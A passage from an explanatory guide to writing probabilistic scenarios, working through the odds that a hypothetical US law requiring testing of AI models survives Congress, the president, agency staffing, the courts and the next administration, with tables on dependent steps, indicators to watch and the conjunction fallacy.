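If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the law is about twice as likely to fail at some step as to work throughout.

The five ways of failing can be grouped into two outcomes. The first two leave the country without a testing law, which has a 36 percent chance. The last three produce a law that does little, which has a 31 percent chance. Adding the case where the law works gives the writer three branches of roughly equal weight. A scenario that covers only whether Congress passes the law would miss the second branch, in which supporters celebrate a victory and companies carry on almost as before.

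In practice, the steps would have different chances. If the president has a 30 percent chance of signing and the other steps stay at 80 percent, the combined chance falls to 12 percent. The writer should therefore spend most of the research on the least likely step.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the five numbers is correct if each is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. A common mistake is to estimate each step on its own and multiply anyway, which is correct only if the steps are independent, and political decisions rarely are.

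Suppose that each step has an 80 percent chance overall, but the country could be in one of two equally likely moods. In the cooperative mood each step has a 95 percent chance, and in the hostile mood 65 percent. The average is still 80 percent. The chance that all five succeed is now:

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ = 0.44

| How the steps are related (illustrative) | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
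| Independent, 80% each | 33% |
| Two moods, 95% or 65% each | 44% |
| All succeed or fail together | 80% |
| Each success makes the next step harder (80%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 60%) | 16% |
| Exactly one step always fails | 0% |

In every row except the fourth, the five steps could each have an 80 percent chance overall, yet the chance that all five happen ranges from 0 to 80 percent across those rows. The fourth row describes a backlash, as when a strict law gives companies more reason to sue and the next president's supporters more reason to demand its repeal.

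When the steps all depend on the country's mood, each success should also raise a writer's estimate that the rest will succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that the other four succeed is 41 percent whether or not Congress has passed the law. With two moods, it rises to 56 percent once the law passes, because passage is evidence that the country is in the cooperative mood.

The statistician Nate Silver made a forecast with the same structure in August 2015, when he listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage put his overall chance at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove the odds wrong, but surviving the early stages was surely evidence that he could survive the later ones.

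A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. If the testing law fails, its supporters might attach it to a defense bill, or a large state might require the same test. If such a route has a 30 percent chance of working after the first one fails, the total chance of success rises from 33 to 53 percent. Americans who lose in one place often try another, so a scenario that gives every decision a single path will overstate the country's paralysis.

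### Signs that would change the probabilities

Writers should choose their indicators before events happen, so they can't later explain away an inconvenient one. The following indicators relate to the five steps of the testing law.

| What to watch | Step | Success looks more likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Senate's plans for an AI committee in 2027 | Congress | The committee can write bills | It can only hold hearings |
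| The bill that carries the testing rules | President | Leaders attach them to a bill he needs | They send him a separate bill |
| The Commerce Department's testing budget | Staff | Congress pays for new posts and the office fills them | Money or nominations stall |
| Rulings on agencies' power over AI companies | Courts | Judges accept broad readings of the law | Judges read it narrowly |
| The leading candidates for 2028 | Next president | Both parties' candidates would keep the tests | One promises to end them |

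It helps to write down in advance how far each sign would move the estimate. For example, a writer who gives the president's signature a 30 percent chance might decide that attaching the testing rules to the defense bill would raise it to 70 percent, which would raise the total from 12 to 29 percent. These numbers are again illustrative, but a critic can see which one to dispute.

Some events affect several steps at once. A fatal accident involving an AI model could bring senators together, persuade the president to sign and make judges reluctant to suspend the rule. Companies' behavior is also a useful sign, because a company that builds a testing facility before the law requires one probably expects the law to last.

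### The objection that detail misleads

Every detail a writer adds makes a story less probable, although readers often find the story more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the second event can't be more likely than the first. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to believe.

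A scenario with a named judge, a Senate vote count and an angry governor can lead readers to make the same error. The safest protection is to attach the probability to the branch and treat the story as one example of it. In the testing case, the branch "a law exists but does little" has a 31 percent chance. A story in which a Texas judge suspends the rule in March 2028 might have a chance well below 1 percent, but it still illustrates that branch well.

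A scenario that leaves out domestic politics still makes assumptions about it. If a testing law simply takes effect, the scenario assumes a 100 percent chance that the Senate, the president, the spending committees, the courts and the next administration will each go along.
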